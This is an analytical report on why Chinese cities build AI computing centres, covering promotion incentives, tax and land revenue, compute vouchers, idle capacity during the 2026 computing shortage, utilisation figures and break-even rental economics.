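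Local officials have only a few years to impress their superiors. Large infrastructure projects help them do this, and officials often time the showiest ones, known in Chinese as "political achievements", to help them win promotion. A computing centre can be built quickly enough for the official who approves it to still be in office when it opens. Meishan's new telecoms hub, for example, took two years and five months to build. If customers don't come, the official's successor may have to deal with the consequences.

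Researchers disagree about whether economic growth helps local leaders get promoted. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, if their provinces' economies performed better. Later researchers extended the idea to cities and described a "promotion tournament", in which the leader whose area grows fastest wins promotion.

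Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, collected data on prefecture leaders and found no correlation between growth and promotion in any model he tried. He then repeated the main studies that had found one, and their results either came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the method. Wiebe thinks a promotion tournament may exist among county leaders, which would be relevant to places like Jiashan, but he concedes that the county-level evidence is only a correlation.

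By contrast, *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) finds that growth in prefectures predicted promotion throughout 2004 to 2020, though much more weakly in recent years. Both findings suggest that growth alone is now a poor way for a mayor to win promotion. Wiebe also notes that officials might want growth even if it never helped their careers, because their governments need the tax revenue.

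### Taxes and land

Value-added tax (VAT) brought in 6.67 trillion yuan in 2024, China Daily reported. A firm charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid to suppliers, so the tax depends on the value the firm adds. Local governments used to keep a quarter of the revenue. In 2016 the central government raised their share to half, initially for a transition period, which it later extended, according to China Services Info's *China cracks hard nut with new tax reform*. The local half goes to the place where firms produce the goods, wherever the buyers live.

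Suppose a car plant in Chongqing adds 1 billion yuan of value a year and sells all its cars in Guangdong. At a VAT rate of 13 per cent, the tax is 130 million yuan, and Chongqing keeps half, or 65 million. Guangdong gets none of that money, although its residents bought the cars. The plant owes VAT even in years when it loses money, because the tax is based on value added, which includes wages, rather than on profit. A city can therefore gain from a factory that sells below full cost, as long as the factory keeps selling.

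"The current VAT system rewards production locations, not consumption hubs," Qiao Baoyun, a professor of public finance in Beijing, told China Daily. An analyst in a later China Daily article said that localities had sometimes favoured home-grown companies and created hidden hurdles for competitors from other provinces. In a presentation, Wang (2026) calls the tax system a critical factor both in creating manufacturing overcapacity and in making it hard to get rid of. Some economists want the government to collect VAT where people consume the goods. Luo Zhiheng of Yuekai Securities said that regions would then compete to attract consumers (Wang and Liu, 2025, *Tax shift seen as boost to consumption*).

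The VAT argument is strong for car plants but weaker for computing centres. An idle centre sells nothing, so it yields no VAT. Even a busy one may owe little at first, because it can deduct the VAT it paid on its expensive machines. The city's gain must therefore come mostly from the companies that cheap computing attracts.

Cities need new taxpayers more than they used to. Local governments have long depended on selling land-use rights to property developers. That income fell by 14.7 per cent in 2025 to 4.15 trillion yuan, the fourth double-digit fall in a row, according to Chen Yikan's *Chinese Local Gov'ts Log Double-Digit Drop in Income From Land Sales* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 it fell by another 25.8 per cent to 1.85 trillion yuan, according to finance ministry figures in 千龙网's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026). That was about 640 billion yuan less than in the same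 months of 2025, while local governments' ordinary revenue, which includes their share of taxes, rose by only about 300 billion yuan.

Demand for AI computing and advanced memory helped raise corporate income tax receipts by 5.9 per cent over the same ten months, according to 央广网's *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (2026). Officials who pursue AI companies are therefore partly following real profits. But those profits belong to firms that already have customers, and opening a computing centre doesn't by itself give a county a share of them.

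Falling land revenue gives cities more reason to build AI and chip hubs, but it also leaves them with less money for subsidies. It is hard to say how much of the construction it explains, because land sales were shrinking in the same years that AI took off.

### Why so many of them choose AI

Cities want more industry for the tax and land revenue, but they choose the same industries as their neighbours largely because of what Beijing rewards.

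Luo and colleagues traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents and work reports. They scored each prefectural leader on innovation, meaning the launch of new local policies that could spread, and on compliance, meaning the early adoption of policies from Beijing. Before 2013, leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on innovation were 8.2 per cent more likely to be promoted, and compliance made no difference. After 2013, innovation no longer improved a leader's chances, while leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on compliance were 7.8 per cent more likely to be promoted. The pattern holds after allowing for local growth, so leaders seem to be rewarded for compliance itself.

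Before 2013, about ten prefectures adopted a typical central policy within three years, and afterwards the number nearly tripled. The wording of local documents also moved closer to Beijing's, even when Luo and colleagues excluded slogans from the comparison.

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, found the same turning point with a different method. They used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policy documents among some 3 million that governments issued between 2000 and 2022, and recorded which industries each city supported. Cities followed their own province most closely. Their choices had little connection with Beijing's before 2013, but clearly followed Beijing's as well after that. The average city supports only 7 per cent of industries in a given year, so the overlap between cities can't be explained simply by each one backing nearly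 everything.

The tendency to follow higher levels of government was stronger in poorer cities and in provinces with more cities, where more officials compete for the same promotions. It was weaker where local leaders had personal ties to provincial officials, such as a shared home town or college. Fang and colleagues suggest that these ties give leaders more freedom to do what suits their city.

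Luo and colleagues found that policies were slightly less alike in prefectures whose leaders had similar backgrounds and were therefore likely to compete for the same posts, probably because adopting a rival's policy adds to the rival's record. Officials don't have this worry when a priority comes from Beijing. Every mayor can build a computing centre and claim to be following the national plan, even if a neighbouring mayor did it first.

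Most of this evidence stops in 2020, long before AI Plus, so applying it to today's hubs requires some inference. Fang and colleagues also found that local governments cited central policies slightly less often after 2018, which could mean that the trend towards compliance has weakened. But Chongqing brought the 70 per cent AI target forward by a year, which suggests that the trend hasn't weakened much.

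Fang and colleagues also found that cities were more likely to support industries in which they already had a relatively large amount of business capital. This is evidence against the strongest form of the first premise, that cities ignore economics when they choose. Existing capital is a sensible basis for choosing, but it doesn't guarantee customers. For example, a city with many electronics factories may be good at assembling servers but have nobody to rent them.

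The research suggests that officials have career and tax reasons to build what Beijing favours before any customer has signed, but that they also consider local strengths. None of these studies measured how much officials consider demand from paying customers.

### Compute vouchers

*警惕算力招商内卷* (roughly, "Beware the race to attract investment with computing power"), a 2026 article in Xinhua's weekly magazine *Outlook*, reported that many places had begun offering compute vouchers to attract companies. Some had added vouchers for AI models and data.

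The subsidies vary widely. One southern city lets a company claim up to 10 million yuan a year in vouchers for training AI models, while a provincial capital in the north-east caps them at 1 million. Some of the largest cities in the Yangtze delta, the region around Shanghai, pay as much as 50 per cent of a company's computing costs. In some places a company can get even more by combining subsidies from several levels of government.

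These differences matter a great deal to a young company. If it spends 20 million yuan a year on computing and both cities offer to pay half, it gets 10 million in the southern city but only 1 million, or 5 per cent of its bill, in the north-eastern one because of the limit there. Poorer cities can't easily match the higher offer. Lian reports that Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers. Five companies claiming 10 million each would use it all.

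Local officials in the Yangtze delta told *Outlook* that they knew they should develop AI in a way that suited local conditions and their budgets, but they were afraid of missing an opportunity and falling behind neighbouring cities. One city in the region, which is strong in manufacturing and has little local demand for computing, introduced vouchers because the cities around it had done so. Some of the vouchers went unclaimed.

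Unclaimed vouchers suggest weak demand, with too few companies wanting the computing even at a reduced price. Difficult paperwork or a better offer in a nearby city could also explain them, but a city that had started from its customers' needs would probably have noticed either problem before issuing the vouchers.

*Outlook* also describes a large computing centre where local demand came to less than a third of capacity. This shows that whoever sized it wasn't planning mainly for local users, but it doesn't prove overcapacity, because customers from elsewhere could still fill the centre, as they do in Hohhot. The magazine names neither this place nor the city with the unclaimed vouchers, and doesn't estimate how many similar cases exist.

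Subsidies can also attract the wrong companies. Some firms set up a local branch for the money, and officials in a hurry to sign them find it hard to judge whether they will do anything useful. If a subsidised AI company fails, the government can recover few assets. Computing vouchers go to users rather than suppliers. A manager at one local state firm said it ran its computing centre partly to help the government attract investors and could not cover the wear on its machines.

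### When competition between cities helps

One reasonable defence of this local investment is that nobody knows in advance which AI companies will succeed, and many cities investing separately may find more of them than one ministry would. Hefei, the capital of Anhui, is the usual example of a city whose investments paid off. Several people told *Outlook* that vouchers for public computing platforms can lower a young company's start-up costs. In Taizhou, according to the statistics bureau's newspaper, makers of industrial moulds have used computing to cut their design time from three days to half a day.

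The case for local experimentation is strongest when cities try different things. Luo and colleagues found that the industrial policies local governments adopted without Beijing's involvement fitted local supply chains better than policies that came from above. These local policies also matched where private firms had already wanted to invest. Policies that fitted better led to more output, patents and exports. If twenty cities subsidise the same kind of computing in the same way, the later ones add capacity, but officials learn little from them.

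Cities that support an industry late also appear to benefit less from it. Fang and colleagues ranked about 330 cities by when each first supported an industry. Support was generally associated with more new firms and investment, but the later a city joined, the less extra investment it got. Firms in the late cities saw smaller gains in revenue and profit, and sometimes losses. Those cities were also less likely to choose industries that suited them, and they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. Fang and colleagues present these results as descriptive, so some late cities may have done badly for other reasons. Still, a county that starts on AI computing in 2026 could face similar problems.

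For competition to work, local governments also need to be able to end projects that fail. Only 6 per cent of the policy documents that Fang and colleagues studied encourage local innovation, and only 2 per cent explicitly allow for mistakes. Officials who can't safely admit that an experiment has failed have a strong incentive to keep funding it.

A subsidy that lowers one company's costs may not benefit the country as a whole. *Outlook* describes a Jiangsu software company that formed a joint venture in Shanghai, attracted by the city's computing subsidies and help finding a partner. If the company would have done the same work at home, Shanghai has gained a taxpayer at Jiangsu's expense, and the public has paid for the move. The subsidy is easier to justify when it lets a company do something it could not otherwise afford, and when the company has a good chance of covering its own costs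 later.

A young company needs customers more than cheap machines. Early in 2026, a maker of chip-design software moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai. Its deputy general manager, Yao Feng, told *Outlook* that the company was drawn by Shanghai's concentration of related firms and the city's support for trying out its products.

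## Idle computing centres alongside a shortage of computing power

City officials can have poor reasons for building AI computing centres and still find customers for them. The warning's second premise, that capacity will exceed viable demand, must therefore be tested separately, and the evidence on computing has already reversed once. In early 2025 some Chinese developers were selling off AI chips they couldn't rent out. A year later Chinese AI companies were turning customers away because they had too few chips. Yet many local centres had spare machines in both years.

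### The idle centres of 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese local governments, state telecoms operators and private investors put money into data centres where companies could train similar models. Developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Local publications reported that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle.

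Che reports in *Tech war* that Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC, warned in April 2024 that many places were building computing centres to suit suppliers' sales plans and that China had few popular AI applications to use them. An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Che that provincial governments gave little thought to how a centre would operate once it was built. Helen Fang of HSBC said the idle centres tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far north-east, still signed a deal in May 2024 for a 14-billion-yuan centre.

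Customers' needs changed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model matched one of OpenAI's best at a lower cost, and anyone could download it. Companies that had planned to train their own models could now adapt R1 instead. They still needed computing for inference, but many of the new centres suited long training runs and were far from users. In Zhengzhou, operators gave away compute vouchers. A project manager said everyone seemed to be selling Nvidia chips but few were buying.

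The 80 per cent figure is less reliable than its wide use suggests. It was an upper limit for new capacity, taken from local press reports. A JPMorgan report later gave the same figure for China's data centres in general. Xinzhi Guanchasuo objects that this mixes web hosting, cloud services and supercomputers with AI centres. Free vouchers and chip sales separately point to a glut in 2024 and 2025, since one would expect both from operators without customers. Sixth Tone reports that the NDRC was worried enough to set a goal of having at least 60 per cent of data centres in use by the end of the year.

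The slump for the better AI machines lasted a year or two, much less than the five to seven years an excess must last before Mayr and colleagues call it overcapacity.

### Token growth and the rationing of April 2026

China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026). In July 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) put daily use at several hundred trillion.

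AI agents account for much of the recent growth. A chatbot answers a question once, whereas an agent makes a plan, calls other programs, reads the results and tries again, using tokens at every step. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur estimate that a single task used to take tens of tokens and can now take tens of thousands, or even hundreds of thousands (Zhao, 2026, *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*).

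Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes how AI companies could not keep up with demand by April 2026. In January, the AI model developer Zhipu cut sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their earlier level. It raised prices in February and March and gave subscribers refunds in April. DeepSeek's service went down for nearly 12 hours in late March. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and its premium package often sold out. Tencent and Baidu set quotas for heavy users of their clouds. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its chatbot Doubao during the Spring Festival holiday to save chips.

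Rationing by itself is weak evidence of viable demand, since anything sells out if it is cheap enough. The price increases are better evidence, because Zhipu charged more and still had more customers than it could serve. In the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, the Shanghai economist Guo (2026) also reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips were running close to full load and had already sold their new capacity. Some high-end cards that owners had written down over five years were again worth 70 per cent of their original price. Old cards hold their value like that only when people will pay well to use them. Yicai Global also quotes Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud, who said computing rental grew by 62 per cent in the first quarter from a year earlier, though it isn't clear whether Xie meant the amount rented or the money paid.

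Meanwhile, construction continued rapidly. The official count of AI computing capacity rose from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 (Gao, *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布*, 2026) to 1,882 in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,592 in September (Xinhua, *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%*, 2026).

| End of | AI computing capacity (EFLOPS) | Added since the previous row |
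|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 802 in six months |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 in three months |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 in three months |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 in three months |

Annual growth in capacity slowed from 177 per cent in June to 146 per cent in September, but only because it was measured from a larger base. Builders added more capacity in the third quarter than in either of the previous two quarters. In the first quarter, when the rationing began, capacity grew by 18 per cent and token use by 40 per cent.

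Some estimates of the shortage are invalid, however. Guo finds a gap of about 17 per cent between June's capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS and demand for high-end AI computing in 2026, which he puts at 2,576.5 EFLOPS. But IDC and Inspur published that second figure as a forecast of China's capacity in 2026, not demand. Guo has therefore compared supply in June with forecast supply for later in the year. By the end of September, the official count of capacity had already passed that forecast.

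### What the utilisation figures count

Xinhua's English service called China's rack occupancy, 71.4 per cent in June 2026, a utilisation rate. This was not simply a mistranslation, because an official glossary of data-centre terms on the Beijing city government's website defines utilisation as the share of racks in use and treats "rack-up rate" as another name for it.

Although the rate doesn't measure how busy AI chips are, it shows that almost 29 per cent of racks were empty at the end of June, when AI companies had been rationing their services for months. Guo contrasts China's low use of AI chips with a forecast that only 1 per cent of data-centre space in North America will be vacant. It would be fairer to compare that forecast with China's share of empty racks, and the difference is still very large.

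The most quoted utilisation rate for AI centres, 36.8 per cent, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). According to Huxiu, it is based on 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, of which 1.4 billion were used. This count can't cover all of China's AI computing. About 434,000 chips running for all 8,760 hours of the year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours. At 0.312 PFLOPS each, the rated speed of Nvidia's A100, a widely used older chip, they would provide about 135 EFLOPS. Chips three times as fast would provide about 410 EFLOPS, but China's official total in mid-2025 was 788 EFLOPS.

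A large part of the country's machines must therefore be missing from CAICT's count. The most likely omissions are the machines that internet companies run for their own services, which are probably among the busiest. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly any cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. If this explanation is right, the true national average is above 36.8 per cent, though nobody has published it.

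Another popular estimate puts average use below 30 per cent. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) traces it to Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, who multiplied the chips' average load of about half (0.5) by the share of their rated speed they reach when working, about 60 per cent (0.6), to get 0.3. Huxiu infers that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is wasted. But a centre with every chip rented and working around the clock would still score only 60 per cent on Zhang's formula, because no chip reaches its rated speed for long. Only the 0.5 bears on whether centres lack customers. Huxiu also treats CAICT's figure as independent confirmation of Zhang's, although CAICT's measures hours of use and Zhang's combines hours with speed.

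Some idle chips are already rented out. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that most customers, apart from the makers of large models, find it hard to use more than 20 per cent of the chips they rent for a single line of business. The claim is plausible, although Fang has an interest in making it because DataCanvas bills customers by the computing they use. It also means that better sharing could make a glut worse. Five customers who each use a fifth of a rented machine could in theory share one, which would leave operators with four more machines to rent out.

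### Why the idle machines don't relieve the shortage

Inner Mongolia, a region north and west of Beijing with plenty of wind and solar power, has both idle computing centres and a shortage of computing power. The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, reported in July 2026 that a computing park there was using less than half of its capacity, and less than 20 per cent of a mixed pool of domestic chips. In September Huxiu reported that an unnamed park in western China was also less than half used and was losing tens of millions of yuan a year. Its new hall for 100,000 domestic chips had filled less than 20 per cent of its racks. The two reports may describe the same park.

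The city of Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, can barely build data centres fast enough to meet demand. Huxiu lists DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple among the companies drawn to it and a few similar cities, and credits its low electricity prices, helpful government and short distance from Beijing. Its data centres, including planned ones, totalled about 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026, though it is unclear how much of that was running. In 2025, 1.2 gigawatts were in operation. Even so, a data centre in a remote place with cheap power evidently need not stand empty.

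The Economic Observer gave several explanations for the idle capacity: incompatible chips, clusters too small for large customers, network delay, data that is not allowed to leave a province, and halls still waiting for electricity. Some of these problems are easier to fix than others.

Training a model on a mix of fast and slow chips can leave the fast ones idle, because every chip normally has to finish its share of a step before any can begin the next. If a pool has 500 chips of one make and 500 of another that are twice as fast, and all get equal shares, the fast ones wait half the time and the pool loses a third of its combined speed. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but must then write and test software for both makes. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists the cost of rewriting code for different chips as one of three main obstacles to using China's AI computing well.

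Local governments are partly responsible for the idle capacity. Che reported in 2024 that officials had tacitly ordered many government-backed projects to prefer Chinese chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that those chips worked only with certain models. Guo finds that centres with chips from smaller brands are mostly idle, while Nvidia and Huawei machines are almost fully used. American export controls explain why centres couldn't simply buy Nvidia's best chips, but they don't explain why the centres chose so many different makes.

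**Size.** Guo also gives rates by the size of the centre:

| Chips in the centre | Use |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Racks over 70% full, servers 25–40% used |
| Around 1,000, leading projects | 60–85% |
| Around 1,000, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% |
| Under 500 | No rate given; a price war, with most losing money |

Although large AI developers need large clusters, the best centres of around 1,000 chips, which take both training and inference work, report roughly twice the server utilisation of the giant ones. Guo doesn't say how each rate was measured, so the comparison is rough. But the wide range among centres of the same size suggests that good operators and real customers matter more than scale. In 2025 CAICT had also found large differences in utilisation and singled out centres led by local governments or state firms as needing improvement.

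One exception is a small centre in Lichuan, a very remote city in the mountains of Hubei. It has only about 150 PFLOPS, less than 0.01 per cent of the national total, and Xinhua puts its utilisation at over 80 per cent. Xinhua doesn't explain whether that figure refers to racks or chips, but the centre has at least one customer with a practical reason to use a local facility, a satellite ground station next door that sends its data there for processing.

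Western China had 32.6 per cent of the country's AI computing power in June 2026, while market estimates that Guo cites give it only 11 per cent of the demand. The east had 55.9 per cent of the computing power and 74 per cent of the demand. This mismatch is partly deliberate, because western centres are supposed to serve eastern customers under a national scheme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". It creates excess capacity only if eastern work doesn't reach them. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, argues that the work often hasn't reached them. Remote regions lacked fibre links for large volumes of data, and some western centres had only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity in use.

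Rules that keep data inside a province are a harder obstacle, because a faster network can't remove them. A customer under such a rule can't send that data to cheap machines in the next province.

After touring China's AI industry, Rui Ma of the media company Tech Buzz China told Fortune (2025) that supplying enough electricity for data centres was no longer in question there. Even if China generates enough electricity, a particular data hall can stand idle while it waits for a cable or a substation. A hall without power can't be used to judge demand, and it may fill soon after the grid company connects it.

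### How much network delay matters

The Economic Observer wrongly claims that a delay of even a few milliseconds rules out running customer service and image generation in distant centres. If this were true, it would exclude much of the inference work that western China hopes to attract.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a message sent over 1,500 kilometres of fibre and back takes at least 15 milliseconds. Detours and switching equipment add more, and Guo reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai.

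A few kinds of work can't be done with this delay. CAICT says that cloud gaming, in which a distant computer draws the picture and sends it to the player, usually needs a delay under 20 milliseconds. At 60 pictures a second, a new one is due about every 17 milliseconds. CAICT also describes a battery factory whose inspection system processes each image within 10 milliseconds on machines close to the production line. Self-driving cars have similar needs.

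By contrast, a model usually takes a second or more to write a customer-service reply, and often several seconds to produce an image. An extra 15 milliseconds makes no noticeable difference to either, and even 100 milliseconds adds little. Delay matters more in spoken conversation because callers notice short pauses, but they would not notice a few extra milliseconds. An agent may exchange messages with a customer's computer many times during one job. Fifty exchanges at 100 milliseconds each would add five seconds, which is tolerable if the job takes several minutes.

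So distance rules out much less work than operators of idle centres may want to believe. Poor connections can still be expensive or unreliable, and moving huge training datasets takes time. But if a western centre has adequate fibre and still can't find inference work, the problem is more likely to be its chips, software or sales.

### How lasting the demand is

Token use rose about 1,400-fold between early 2024 and March 2026, but the number of machines did not have to rise as much because better software, smaller models and faster chips greatly reduced the computing needed for each token. So far, use has grown faster than these savings, which is why there was a shortage. If the savings overtook the growth in use, the need for machines could fall even while token use kept rising.

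Forecasts don't show which will happen. IDC and Inspur, which sells servers, expect China's token use to grow by about 3,500 per cent a year, apparently from 2026 to 2030. That is a 36-fold increase each year, or about 1.7 million-fold over four years. In the same forecast, China's computing capacity grows only fourfold, to 10,524 EFLOPS. For both to be right, the computing needed for each token would have to fall by a factor of about 400,000.

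Widespread use of AI does not always bring in enough revenue to cover its costs. Gao reports that 457 million people in China used AI to answer questions by the end of 2025, and many popular chatbots are free. China's AI industry has weak profits, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland's research institute, because companies that give their models away are counting on later revenue. Paid subscriptions can lose money too. Caixin reports that in April the American company Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using outside agents such as OpenClaw under their ordinary plans, because the agents used more tokens than the flat monthly fee covered.

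A loss-making AI company can keep renting from a computing centre for as long as its investors fund it. Much of the demand for computing power comes from companies with stronger finances. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion, largely in cloud computing and data centres, and Tencent's investment nearly tripled to 53 billion yuan in the second quarter. Both can keep spending for years, but they choose their own chips and sites and have little reason to rent computing power from a county.

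Compute vouchers probably matter little to the national total. Lian puts Hohhot's yearly vouchers at 50 million yuan, which is tiny beside a national market for AI computing services that CAICT puts at more than 130 billion yuan in 2025. But vouchers could matter a lot to a small centre whose few customers all use them. Other subsidies lower the price of computing less visibly. The Strategist reports that some data centres with Chinese chips have paid up to 50 per cent less for electricity since November 2025.

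Demand for computing power also depends on the kind of work AI does, which matters particularly for manufacturing cities such as Chongqing and Wuhan. Agents have spread fastest in coding and office work, because the tasks are already digital and the results are easy to check. IDC and Inspur found that no agents in manufacturing, healthcare or energy were yet running core business in a complete cycle of action, feedback and improvement. They expect this to begin in three to five years. The industry ministry reports that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers use AI, according to Zhou and Tang. Both findings can be true if most of these manufacturers use AI for limited tasks such as inspection, which need far less computing power than fleets of agents.

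American policy could bring some demand back to China. Chinese companies have been renting computing power abroad because they can't buy enough good chips at home. According to Huxiu, about a third of the $49 billion in data-centre investment in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, is Chinese. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

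If the rule works, Chinese companies will have to move some of that work home, where good clusters are already full. They would have more reason to adapt their software to domestic chips, and some idle centres would gain customers. But the rule could reduce demand by slowing the companies down. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Companies that can't train their models on a poor-quality cluster in Gansu also won't rent it if they lose access to computing in Malaysia.

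### A glut of unsuitable machines or a passing mismatch

The Strategist argues that the glut is real. It says competition between local governments produced scattered centres with incompatible chips and too few skilled operators, and that many of these centres risk becoming stranded assets, meaning investments that will never earn back their cost. The timing supports this view, because many of the idle centres still didn't fill in spring 2026, when leading AI companies were turning away business for lack of machines.

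Others see a mismatch that better management can correct. Xinzhi Guanchasuo rejects the idea that China has a computing surplus, because good capacity is scarce and only poor capacity goes unsold. Guo expects shortages to be normal for the next five years and notes that a new centre usually takes two to three years to build, so supply lags whenever customers' needs change. The government is connecting scattered centres so that customers can find spare machines. Poor scheduling, which Liang lists as one cause of idleness, is also cheaper to fix than a bad choice of chip.

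Whether small idle centres fill up depends largely on how much of the shift from training to inference is still to come. Smaller centres can handle inference, so growth in that work should help them. According to CAICT's 2026 report, training still accounts for over 70 per cent of demand, and inference will reach a similar share in future. If so, many small centres will get busier. Guo, however, puts training at only 25 per cent of AI computing already. In that case most of the shift has happened, and the rest is unlikely to fill the centres that are still empty.

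The second premise is false for large, well-run clusters with Nvidia or Huawei chips, since customers have been queuing for those at rising prices. It is probably true of many smaller centres with less popular chips, especially those owned by local state firms. Their share of the total is uncertain. Guo gives telecoms operators 28 per cent of the market, public cloud companies 25 per cent and specialist computing firms 22 per cent, which leaves about a quarter for local state platforms. Guo attributes most of the idle capacity to these platforms and the weaker specialist firms.

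A mismatch can also become a glut if it lasts too long, because the machines lose value while engineers adapt the software. Huxiu counts nearly 400 more centres planned or under construction. Unlike the owners of idle centres, their builders can still choose widely used chips and sign customers before the equipment arrives.

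## What a computing centre must earn to cover its costs

A computing centre can make money with half its machines idle or lose money with all of them rented, depending mainly on what the machines cost, how much rent they earn and how long they last. Builders can use these figures to estimate how many customers a centre needs to cover its full cost.

### The break-even rule

A centre breaks even if

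u ≥ (P ÷ L + M) ÷ R

where u is the share of time that customers rent the machines (used or not), P is the purchase price, L is the service life in months, M is the monthly running cost and R is the monthly rent.

In April 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan in China and rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters. These were largely grey-market prices, because the United States restricts sales of the B300 to China. If the server lasts five years and costs 15,000 yuan a month to run, its total cost is 131,667 yuan a month, of which 116,667 is the purchase price. At the highest rent, the owner must rent it out 69 per cent of the time to break even.

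In late 2025 the same server cost about 4 million yuan, so an owner who bought then needs to rent it out only 43 per cent of the time to cover its costs. At the same rents and 55 per cent utilisation, a centre that bought then makes a profit, while one that bought identical machines in April makes a loss. A utilisation rate is therefore a poor guide to a centre's finances unless one also knows when it bought its machines.

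The table applies the same two assumptions, a five-year life and running costs of 15,000 yuan a month, to other servers.

| Server | Price (million yuan) | Monthly rent (yuan) | Break-even rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, bought late 2025 | 4.0 | 190,000 | 43% |
| B300, bought April 2026 | 7.0 | 190,000 | 69% |
| H200, bought February 2025 | 2.45 | 140,000 | 40% |
| H200, at its April 2026 value | 3.0 | 140,000 | 46% |
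| H100, at the earlier peak rent | 2.1 | 180,000 | 28% |
| H100, at the 2025 rent | 2.1 | 75,000 | 67% |

The H200 prices come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026), and the rent comes from SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026), published in August. Rent quotes vary a lot. A dealer interviewed that month for Huxiu's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026) put the top H200 rent at 105,000 yuan, which would raise the 46 per cent figure to 62 per cent.

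TechSpot reported the two H100 rents in 2025, during the slump. The H100 price is estimated from the 2023 announcement by Lianhua, an MSG maker, that it would buy 330 Nvidia servers for 693 million yuan, or 2.1 million each. At a rent of 50,000 yuan, the bottom of TrendForce's typical range before the recovery, such a server would have to be rented for every hour of its life to cover its costs.

H100 owners have recovered less than talk of a shortage suggests. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) put most quotes in July 2026 at 75,000 to 80,000 yuan, about the level TechSpot had called a collapse a year earlier. At those prices, an operator that had planned on 180,000 yuan was still earning less than half that.

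The running cost of 15,000 yuan is probably high. If a B300 server draws 15 kilowatts, cooling adds a fifth and electricity costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the monthly power bill is about 6,600 yuan. *算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻* (Li and Wang, 2026), a study from the credit-rating agency Dagong, cites a CAICT figure that electricity makes up 60 to 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. That implies total running costs of 9,400 to 11,000 yuan a month. Even if running costs were 30,000 yuan, the B300 bought in April would break even at 77 per cent, only eight points higher, because the purchase price matters far more.

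Running costs also don't fall in proportion to the number of customers. Li and Wang note that data centres usually have two complete power supplies, each large enough for every rack at full load. An operator with few customers therefore still has to pay for a large connection. Staff and cooling costs are partly fixed too. TechSpot reported that some operators in the slump left whole sites idle rather than run them at a loss. These fixed costs may explain why, although a rent of 75,000 yuan was well above the cost of running one server.

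The rule leaves out the cost of borrowing, which is part of full cost. At an assumed interest rate of 6 per cent, repaying 7 million yuan over five years takes about 135,000 yuan a month, which raises the break-even rate from 69 to 79 per cent.

### Five years is a long time for a rent to hold

The largest assumption in these sums is that the rent stays the same for five years. If the B300's rent instead starts at 190,000 yuan a month and falls by 20 per cent a year, a server that is never idle would bring in 7.66 million yuan over five years. The owner who paid 7 million yuan for the server would spend 7.9 million including running costs, and so would lose money even if it were always rented. The owner who paid 4 million would still break even with it rented 64 per cent of the time.

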